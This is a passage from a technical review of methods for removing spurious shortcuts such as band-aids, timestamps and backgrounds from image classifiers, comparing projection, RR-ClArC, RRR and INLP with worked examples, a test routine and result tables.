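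A pruned network can recover with further training. In the 2019 ablation study, one round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, and the remaining accuracy loss was under four points even with about 80% of the filters in the most important layers removed. Training a pruned classifier on data that still contain the shortcut could also restore the shortcut.

### Paths around the edit

A residual network adds each block's output to its input. If the artifact's component is 2 in the input and the block adds 3, the sum is 5. Editing only the block's output leaves the 2 from the input, while editing after the addition removes all 5. DenseNets need more care, because each layer in a dense block receives the outputs of all earlier layers in that block.

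An artifact can also escape an edit by spreading across the image. Wang and Lu studied this before designing Evidence Reset. For each test, they ran a classifier on an image and on a copy without the cue, such as a Waterbirds picture without its background. They then repeated the first run, but at one layer they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the cue-free run. Their measure of success is the share of the cue's effect that this removes:

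```
W = (score with cue − score after replacement)
    / (score with cue − score of the cue-free image)
```

If the score is 8 with the cue, 3 without it and 7 after the replacement, *W* is 0.2, so 80% of the effect survives. They also measured how much of the difference between the two runs still lay at the cue's original location.

Wang and Lu tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. In 80% to 89% of cases, the difference spread beyond the cue's location before *W* fell. In 86% to 93% of cases, *W* later dropped and stayed low, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network. They call this evidence lock-in. From then on, erasing the cue at its own location did little, because other locations already carried its influence. The best replacement before lock-in gave worst-group accuracy 6.1 to 8.6 points higher than the best one after it.

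Lock-in is a problem for edits made only at the artifact's location. It doesn't rule out a late projection, because the projection can cover every position of a convolutional layer, including those the artifact's influence has spread to. In a vision transformer, the projection would also have to cover the class token.

Wang and Lu also show why accuracy is a weak test of whether the head still uses a cue. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 91.0% with GroupDRO, which trains a network to do well on its worst group, and 91.4% with a method that resets the activations at one fixed layer. But the cue's remaining influence on the predicted probabilities was 0.64 with GroupDRO and 0.27 with the reset. By the paper's definition, an uncorrected network should score exactly 1 on this measure, but the reported value is 0.89. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the ordering is more trustworthy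 than the exact values.

### Features that stand in for the artifact

Even after a perfect edit, a network can still use features that correlate with the artifact. In the photographs of men, visible collars went with visible ears, so a network that no longer used collars could still use ears as evidence for "male". Similarly, when researchers altered biographies so that a linear classifier could no longer detect gender, most of the accuracy gap between men and women remained.

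Another shortcut can also become more damaging once the first is removed. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) models this with a linear classifier that adds up evidence from the legitimate feature and several shortcuts. Suppose the legitimate feature contributes 1, the background 1.5 and a nearby object 1, where a shortcut's contribution is positive if it agrees with the true label and negative if it conflicts. The classifier is right when the total is above zero.

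| Background | Object | Total before | Total after removing the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Agrees | Conflicts | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Conflicts | Agrees | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Conflicts | Conflicts | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The third group was classified correctly only because the object outweighed part of the background's influence. Alavi proves that removing a shortcut in this model never lowers worst-group accuracy, but can cause individual groups that were classified correctly to be misclassified. In simulations, 98.4% of the predicted deteriorations occurred. This could explain the "Whac-a-Mole" effect that Li, Evtimov and colleagues described in 2023, in which suppressing one shortcut appears to strengthen another.

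Alavi's theory is about retraining on edited images, but the same arithmetic applies to deleting a shortcut's contribution from a frozen linear head. The head gives the background the same weight as before, and the object's evidence no longer offsets it. More errors on conflicting backgrounds after removing the object therefore do not necessarily mean that the removal failed.

### A test routine

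The tests below need images that played no part in fitting the direction, choosing the units or deciding when to stop.

1. **Balance the test data.** The artifact should be equally common in every class. Otherwise a probe can succeed by recognising the class. In ISIC 2019, where about half of the images without band-aids show moles, a probe that detected only moles would be right on 75% of a test set with equal numbers of band-aid and clean images. Since there are no melanomas with band-aids, one has to paste some in.
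2. **Train new linear probes on the edited activations.** Train one on all classes together and one within each class. The original CAV's classifier won't do, because the projection has disabled that one by design.
3. **Train several kinds of nonlinear probe.** A small neural network, a kernel classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier make a reasonable set. Running them on the unedited activations too shows whether they have enough data to detect the artifact at all.
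4. **Add the artifact to clean images and compare the class scores.** Average the absolute changes, since rises and falls can cancel. Accuracy alone misses changes too small to alter the answer. Probabilities alone can mislead as well: some of Kousar and Zia's edits raised the correct class's average probability while lowering accuracy.
5. **Repeat the comparison with real artifacts.** A pasted band-aid has sharp edges and leaves the surrounding skin untouched, so an edit that handles it may fail on a real one. Painting the artifact out of real photographs gives pairs for this test, although the painting can leave traces of its own.
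6. **Run the probes again at later layers.** The layer just before the class scores is especially useful. Earlier layers may have turned a nonlinear trace into one that a linear probe can find there.
7. **Compare the correction with a shuffled version.** Take the change that the edit makes to each activation and rearrange its entries among the units, in the same order for every image. If this improves poisoned accuracy just as much, removing the artifact isn't the reason for the improvement.

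The shuffled version is a fairer control than a random direction, because projecting out a random direction usually changes the activations much less than projecting out the CAV does. A stable estimate requires several shuffles. For one block of an image transformer, Kousar and Zia estimated that the real removal did 1.65 points more damage than a shuffled one when they used one shuffle, and 0.32 points more when they used ten.

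The pattern of results can help to locate the problem:

| Result after the edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A linear probe finds the artifact at the edited layer | wrong direction, further directions or unpruned copies |
| Only a nonlinear probe finds it there | the artifact shifts different images in different ways |
| Probes fail at the edited layer but succeed later | a path around the edit, or a trace too complex for the earlier probes |
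| Probes succeed, but adding the artifact doesn't change the scores | the head doesn't use what remains |
| Pasted artifacts have no effect, but real ones still do | the pasted artifacts differ from real ones |
| Neither has an effect, but photographs with the artifact still get the wrong class | a companion feature or a second shortcut |

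## What the correction costs on clean data

An edit that removes an artifact can also make the classifier worse on photographs that never contained it. When measured accuracy falls after a correction, there are four possible causes:

1. The test set rewarded the shortcut, so the old accuracy was too high.
2. Legitimate features share the direction or units that the edit removed.
3. The edited activations lie outside the range that the head received in training.
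4. The reference point *z* shifts the class scores of every image.

Only a fall of the first kind is harmless.

### When the old accuracy was too high

If a share *p* of the test images contain the artifact, losing the shortcut can lower accuracy by at most *p*. Band-aids appear in less than 1% of ISIC 2019 images, so a correction that lowers ordinary test accuracy on that dataset by five points must have done other damage.

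This limit doesn't help when every image has some form of the cue, such as a background. Alavi added four two-valued cues to the cat and dog images in CIFAR-10: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating. Each cue agreed with the label 95% of the time. A ResNet-18 trained to tell cats from dogs on these images was 99.2% accurate on new images of the same kind, but the accuracy achievable from the animals alone is about 73%. A perfect correction would therefore lower accuracy on that test set by about 26 points without making the network any worse at recognising cats and dogs.

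Users would still notice the errors that the correction introduces. When Alavi retrained the network to ignore the cues one after another, accuracy fell by 8.5 points even on groups of images whose misleading cues the network already ignored. Most of the fall came when it was retrained to ignore the last cue. The animals in these images were hard to recognise, and the network had been using the remaining cues to classify them correctly.

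### The change in one image's score

Clean samples leave only the other three causes. For a linear head with weights *w* and bias *b*, one can calculate exactly what P-ClArC does to the score of a single image:

```
score before = w·a + b
score after  = w·(a − v (v·(a − z))) + b
change       = −(w·v) (v·(a − z))
```

The change is the product of two factors, so it is zero if either factor is zero. The first, *w*·*v*, is the head's sensitivity to the direction *v*. If it is zero, the edit has no effect, but there was also no shortcut along *v* to correct. The second, *v*·(*a* − *z*), is the image's distance from the reference point along *v*. It is close to zero for every clean image if clean images hardly vary along *v* and *z* is typical of them.

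In the earlier example of a mole without a band-aid, *w*·*v* was 1.4 and the distance was 1.0. The score therefore fell by 1.4, from 0.5 to −0.9.

If the artifact moves an image by δ along *v*, it changes the score by (*w*·*v*)δ. If clean images have a standard deviation of σ along *v*, the edit typically changes their scores by (*w*·*v*)σ. The ratio of the change in clean scores to the artifact effect removed is σ/δ, regardless of the head's weights. The filter CAV is the direction that minimizes this ratio, so projecting it out should disturb clean images less for the same reduction in the artifact's effect, although it leaves more of the artifact behind.

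One can split the distance further, using the mean *m* of all clean activations and the mean *m*ₖ of those in the image's own class *k*:

```
v·(a − z) = v·(m − z) + v·(mₖ − m) + v·(a − mₖ)
```

The term *v*·(*m* − *z*) is the effect of the reference point. It is the same for every image, so it acts like a change in the head's bias. The term *v*·(*m*ₖ − *m*) is the part of the difference between classes that lies along *v*, which the edit deletes. The last term is variation within a class. It may be noise whose removal improves the head, evidence that matters for particular images, or noise that the head was using to cancel other noise.

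Suppose the classifier's score is for "mole" and *w*·*v* is again 1.4. Moles and other lesions are equally common, with moles averaging 1.6 along *v* and other lesions averaging 0.6.

| Reference value along *v* | Mean change for moles | Mean change for other lesions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (clean moles) | 0 | +1.4 |
| 1.1 (all clean images) | −0.7 | +0.7 |

The distance between the two groups' mean scores shrinks by 1.4 in both rows, whatever the choice of *z*. But taking *z* from moles alone also pushes all the other lesions towards "mole". Using the overall mean, or refitting only the biases, would remove this imbalance.

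With several classes, each class has its own weight vector, and a prediction changes only if another class's score overtakes the top one. The effect of removing a direction therefore depends on the difference between two classes' sensitivities to it. Removing a direction that raises all the scores equally changes no predictions.

For a head with more layers, the formula still holds if *w* is replaced with the gradient of the score, averaged along the straight line from the original activation to the edited one. That line may pass through a region that no training image reached, where the gradient could have any value. Negative values after a ReLU are an obvious sign of this. Setting them back to zero is easy but partly undoes the edit. For the edited mole, whose activation was (1.4, −0.3), changing −0.3 to zero raises the component along *v* from 0.6 to 0.84. In the last layer of a vision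 transformer, the sign of a value doesn't help detect the problem because, as Pahde and colleagues note, units there can be positive or negative, with no ReLU before them.

### What to measure before editing

All of these quantities come from the unedited network and a set of clean images, except for the artifact's shift, which needs pairs.

| Quantity | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Each class's sensitivity to *v* | a class that should use similar features has a high value |
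| Mean of *v*·*a* in each class | the means differ between classes |
| Spread of *v*·*a* over clean images | it is large compared with the artifact's shift |
| Difference between *v*·*m* and *v*·*z* | it is far from zero |
| Gap between each image's two highest scores | many gaps are smaller than the change the formula predicts |
| Smallest and largest value of each unit | many edited values fall outside them |

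The class sensitivities are worth checking even when overall accuracy barely drops. When Dreyer and colleagues projected the timestamp out of VGG-16, clean accuracy over all 1,000 ImageNet classes fell by only 0.4 points, which hid the damage to classes such as "digital clock".

The overlap may also depend on the amount of training data. Delzer and Bender warn that legitimate and spurious features may be far from orthogonal when the dataset is small.

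### Erasing a concept that the classifier never used

An overlap between the artifact and the task can also be an accident of how one estimated the direction. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen under conditions that seem ideal. They assume that:

- every unit belongs either to the task or to the concept, and the layers that produce the units stay fixed;
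- a linear classifier could predict the concept perfectly from the concept's own units;
- among the examples closest to that classifier's boundary, the task units also predict the concept.

A classifier trained to predict the concept with the widest possible margin will then also give weight to the task units. This doesn't improve its accuracy, but it tilts the boundary, which increases the distance to the nearest examples.

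A small example shows the effect. Let unit 1 hold the task and unit 2 the concept, each with a sign that gives the class. The common examples are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the rare ones are (1, −2) and (−1, 2). Unit 2 alone separates the concept with a margin of 1. The direction (1, 2)/√5 separates it with a margin of 1.34, so a maximum-margin classifier chooses that direction. After projecting it out,

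```
new unit 1 = 0.8 × task − 0.4 × concept
```

A head that reads only unit 1 did not use the concept before the edit, but it does afterward. For an example with a task value of 1 and a concept value of 3, the edit changes the value the head reads from 1 to −0.4, which changes the predicted class.

INLP would then make things worse by projecting repeatedly. If 90% of the examples are of the common kinds, a new classifier can still guess the concept correctly for 90% of the examples from what is left, because the task predicts the concept. INLP therefore projects again, which removes everything if the representation has only two dimensions. Kumar and colleagues prove that the first projection mixes the task with the concept or removes part of the task alone, and that no later projection can repair this. They also prove that enough further rounds can shrink the whole representation to zero.

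In their experiments, they dropped the assumptions about separate units and margins. They trained text classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so learning the concept could not help them predict the label. A good removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. They then ran INLP with the classifier frozen, varying how often the concept agreed with the task label in the data given to INLP.

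In one task, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words such as "no" and "nothing". INLP reduced the classifier to random guessing at every level of agreement between the concept and the label except 50%, where the two are unrelated. On two collections of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept, accuracy fell below 60% at every agreement level above 50%.

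Stopping early doesn't solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the concept was sentence length. With 80% agreement, accuracy began to drop after about seven projections. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP started, so the edit had created a shortcut. Training a network against an adversary that predicts the concept had a similar effect on another clean classifier.

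These results also mean that a drop in accuracy after a projection doesn't show that the classifier relied on the concept.

Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score to detect such failures. It compares the corrected classifier's accuracy on the rare combinations of concept and label with that of a classifier trained without the shortcut:

```
spuriousness = | 1 − accuracy / accuracy of the clean classifier |
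```

A corrected classifier with 60% accuracy, against 80% for the clean one, scores 0.25. The score doesn't distinguish reliance on the concept from general damage. A classifier that guesses at random between two classes scores 0.375 on the same data, although it doesn't use the input.

Kumar and colleagues expect any method built on a concept classifier to fail in similar ways. The later methods R-LACE and LEACE remove only one direction for a two-valued concept, so they don't keep deleting dimensions until no task information is left. But if the concept and the label are correlated, that direction still contains some task information. SPLINCE and JSE were designed for that case, and JSE has passed a similar test on a clean classifier.

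For an image artifact, estimating the direction within one class or from generated pairs avoids the correlation. In the two-unit case, estimating it from only the examples with a task value of 1 gives exactly (0, 1).

### Projection against fine-tuning

If projection damages clean accuracy, the alternative is to let the head adapt. Three methods do this by fine-tuning:

- **Right for the Right Reasons (RRR)** penalises the gradient of the prediction with respect to the pixels that a mask marks as the artifact.
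- **A-ClArC** adds the artifact's direction to the activations of all training images, so that it no longer predicts the class.
- **RR-ClArC** penalises the squared gradient of the class scores along the CAV.

RR-ClArC and projection act on different factors of the score change. Projection gives every image the same component along *v*, whereas RR-ClArC leaves that component unchanged and trains the head to be nearly insensitive to it. The usual classification loss adjusts the other weights during this training.

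Dreyer and colleagues compared the methods on the same networks. They fine-tuned every network for ten epochs, using ordinary training for those that received only the projection. Each cell gives percent accuracy on clean images, then on images with the artifact.

| Network | Artifact | Uncorrected | Projection | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Brightened X-rays | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
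| | Hidden message | 76.2 / 34.9 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| | Timestamp | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
| | Collars | 93.7 / 82.8 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
| ResNet-18 | Brightened X-rays | 75.1 / 46.3 | 75.0 / 70.7 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
| | Hidden message | 81.8 / 56.8 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
| | Timestamp | 66.7 / 52.9 | 67.0 / 61.7 | 66.5 / 64.0 |
| | Collars | 96.8 / 58.3 | 96.5 / 64.4 | 95.8 / 75.3 |
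| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightened X-rays | 78.2 / 44.3 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| | Hidden message | 84.2 / 62.9 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| | Timestamp | 73.9 / 53.2 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 73.9 / 70.8 |
| | Collars | 96.6 / 58.3 | 96.8 / 55.0 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

Projection reduced performance on clean data by at most 1.1 points in eight of the twelve cases and by 13 to 64.5 points in the other four. RR-ClArC never reduced it by more than 5.5 points. The median loss was lower for projection (about 0.4 points, against 0.8), so the case for fine-tuning is mainly that it avoids the large losses. In every row, RR-ClArC also did at least as well as projection on images with the artifact.

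A-ClArC raised accuracy on images with the artifact in all twelve cases and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 6.5 points. RRR lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.1 points, but it helped little on the brightened X-rays, because there the mask has to cover the whole image and so can't mark which parts the network should ignore.

The comparison slightly favours RR-ClArC and RRR, because the researchers tuned the penalty strength for these methods on validation data, while the projection always removed the whole component. A partial projection might have avoided some of the worst results.

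The hidden message in EfficientNet-B0 shows what the fine-tuning contributes. RR-ClArC freezes everything before the edited layer, and little more than pooling and one linear layer follows it in that network. Clean accuracy was still 78.7% with RR-ClArC, compared with 19.7% after projection. Most of the evidence for the diagnosis must therefore have been available in the activations, but the old weights used it poorly once the component along *v* was fixed. Some of the difference could also come from the penalty being too weak to stop the head from using that component.

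Retraining the last layer can't make up for features that the network never learned. On photographs of birds with two shortcuts, Alavi started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Retraining only its last layer on edited images raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 95.7%, and retraining the whole network raised it to 98.2%. For the cats and dogs, the network had learned from scratch on images full of shortcuts. Retraining its last layer reached only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network.

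Fine-tuning also takes more computation. In VGG-16, A-ClArC takes as long as ordinary training, RR-ClArC about 20% longer and RRR about 73% longer.

### Results on medical images

Pahde and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with larger networks and a vision transformer (ViT). They added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to 20% of the melanomas in ISIC 2019. They printed a timestamp on 10% of the diseased images in HyperKvasir, a set of images from inside the digestive tract, and brightened 10% of the CheXpert chest X-rays that show an enlarged heart. Each cell gives clean accuracy, accuracy with the artifact on every image, and artifact relevance, all in percent. Brightness has no location, so it has no artifact relevance and they didn't use RRR on it.

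| Network | Artifact | Uncorrected | Projection | RRR | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Circle | 85 / 25 / 45 | 42 / 58 / 21 | 82 / 73 / 5 | 82 / 64 / 28 |
| | Timestamp | 97 / 67 / 26 | 78 / 88 / 7 | 97 / 96 / 6 | 96 / 95 / 13 |
| | Brightness | 83 / 53 / – | 77 / 78 / – | – | 83 / 82 / – |
| ResNet50 | Circle | 87 / 28 / 55 | 82 / 59 / 44 | 84 / 51 / 53 | 86 / 76 / 42 |
| | Timestamp | 97 / 62 / 51 | 83 / 92 / 18 | 97 / 82 / 45 | 97 / 96 / 34 |
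| | Brightness | 81 / 44 / – | 72 / 76 / – | – | 82 / 79 / – |
| ViT | Circle | 81 / 27 / 16 | 81 / 30 / 14 | 77 / 59 / 7 | 81 / 31 / 14 |
| | Timestamp | 93 / 42 / 21 | 93 / 43 / 21 | 92 / 54 / 12 | 93 / 42 / 21 |
| | Brightness | 80 / 25 / – | 80 / 32 / – | – | 80 / 31 / – |

In the two convolutional networks, the constant projection lowered accuracy on clean images by 5 to 43 points, while RR-ClArC lowered it by at most 3. The projection results contradict the paper's statement that all the methods kept clean accuracy high. Applying the projection only to flagged images brought clean accuracy back to within a point of the original.

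In five of the six convolutional cases, the projected network was more accurate on images with the artifact than on clean ones. If the projection had removed exactly the artifact's effect, the two accuracies would be about equal. One explanation is that the projection shifted all the scores too far from the artifact's class, and the artifact's remaining effect shifted them partly back. A better reference point or new biases could reduce such an offset.

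Low artifact relevance didn't guarantee the best accuracy. For the timestamp in ResNet50, projection reduced the relevance to 18% and RR-ClArC only to 34%, but RR-ClArC was more accurate on both kinds of image.

In the vision transformer, projection did not lower accuracy on clean images, but it barely helped on images with the circle. RR-ClArC reduced the measured sensitivity along the circle's direction from 1.47 to zero, yet accuracy with the circle rose only from 27% to 31%. The head had stopped responding to the chosen direction but still responded to the circle, so the direction must have missed most of what the head was using. RRR, which doesn't need a direction, was the only method that helped much.

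Projection did best on a heart-monitor dataset. The artifact was a burst of constant signal in the first second of half the recordings of one heart condition. With the burst added to every test recording, the network wrongly diagnosed that condition in 43% of patients who didn't have it. Projection reduced this to 2%, compared with 9% for RR-ClArC and 32% for RRR. With projection, accuracy on clean data stayed at 96%.

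In October 2025, Bender and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, RR-ClArC was still the state of the art among explanation-based corrections, apart from their own method.

### When other shortcuts grow

Clean accuracy can also miss harm from the correction that appears only when a different cue misleads the network. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) argue that suppressing one shortcut often makes a network rely more on others. To study this, they built the UrbanCars dataset, whose two shortcuts, background and object, each match the type of car in 95% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy covers only the case where both cues mislead, so they also measure how far accuracy falls when just one does.

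Just Train Twice retrains a network with extra weight on the images it first got wrong. Alavi reports that on this dataset the method closed the gap for backgrounds but widened the gap for objects to 16.4 points.

The evidence from ImageNet is less clear. When Li and colleagues put a Chinese watermark on all the test images, the overall accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. A ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures, to discourage it from relying on texture, gained 52 points on cartons. That larger gain suggests a stronger watermark shortcut, although the model's overall accuracy fell by only 17.3 points, which suggests a weaker one.

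Both groups of researchers trained at least the last layer of their networks, so the weights could shift towards another shortcut. An edit to a frozen network can't cause that kind of growth, but it can still change the effect of a second shortcut if the two directions overlap. If *u* is the direction of the second shortcut, a linear head's sensitivity to it after the projection is

```
new sensitivity = w·u − (w·v)(v·u)
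```

Suppose *w*·*u* is 1 and *w*·*v* is 2.

| Overlap *v*·*u* | Sensitivity to the second shortcut |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 |
| −0.3 | 1.6 |

If the two shortcuts' directions overlap negatively, removing the first makes the second 60% stronger without any further training, whereas a positive overlap weakens both. One can calculate this effect in advance for any shortcut whose direction is known, and avoid it by projecting out both directions together.

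A nonlinear head can produce the same effect without any overlap. If a score can't exceed 1, and either the background or the object alone can raise it from 0 to 1, then the background makes no difference while the object is there. After an edit removes the object's influence, the score depends on the background.

Removing a shortcut can also lower accuracy on some groups without making the network rely more on another shortcut, because the removed cue had been counteracting a misleading one. Alavi measured this on the bird photographs by retraining the network to ignore one shortcut at a time. Ignoring the background lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Ignoring the watermark lowered accuracy on images with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to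 85.8%.

One can tell the two effects apart by changing the second cue in the same images before and after the edit and comparing how far the class scores move. If they move further after the edit, the classifier has come to rely more on the second cue. Counting changed predictions is less reliable. In a version of the cats-and-dogs experiment with eight cues, changing one cue rarely changed the prediction because the other cues outweighed it. A test based on changed predictions detected no shortcuts in three of five runs, while a test based on scores detected all eight.
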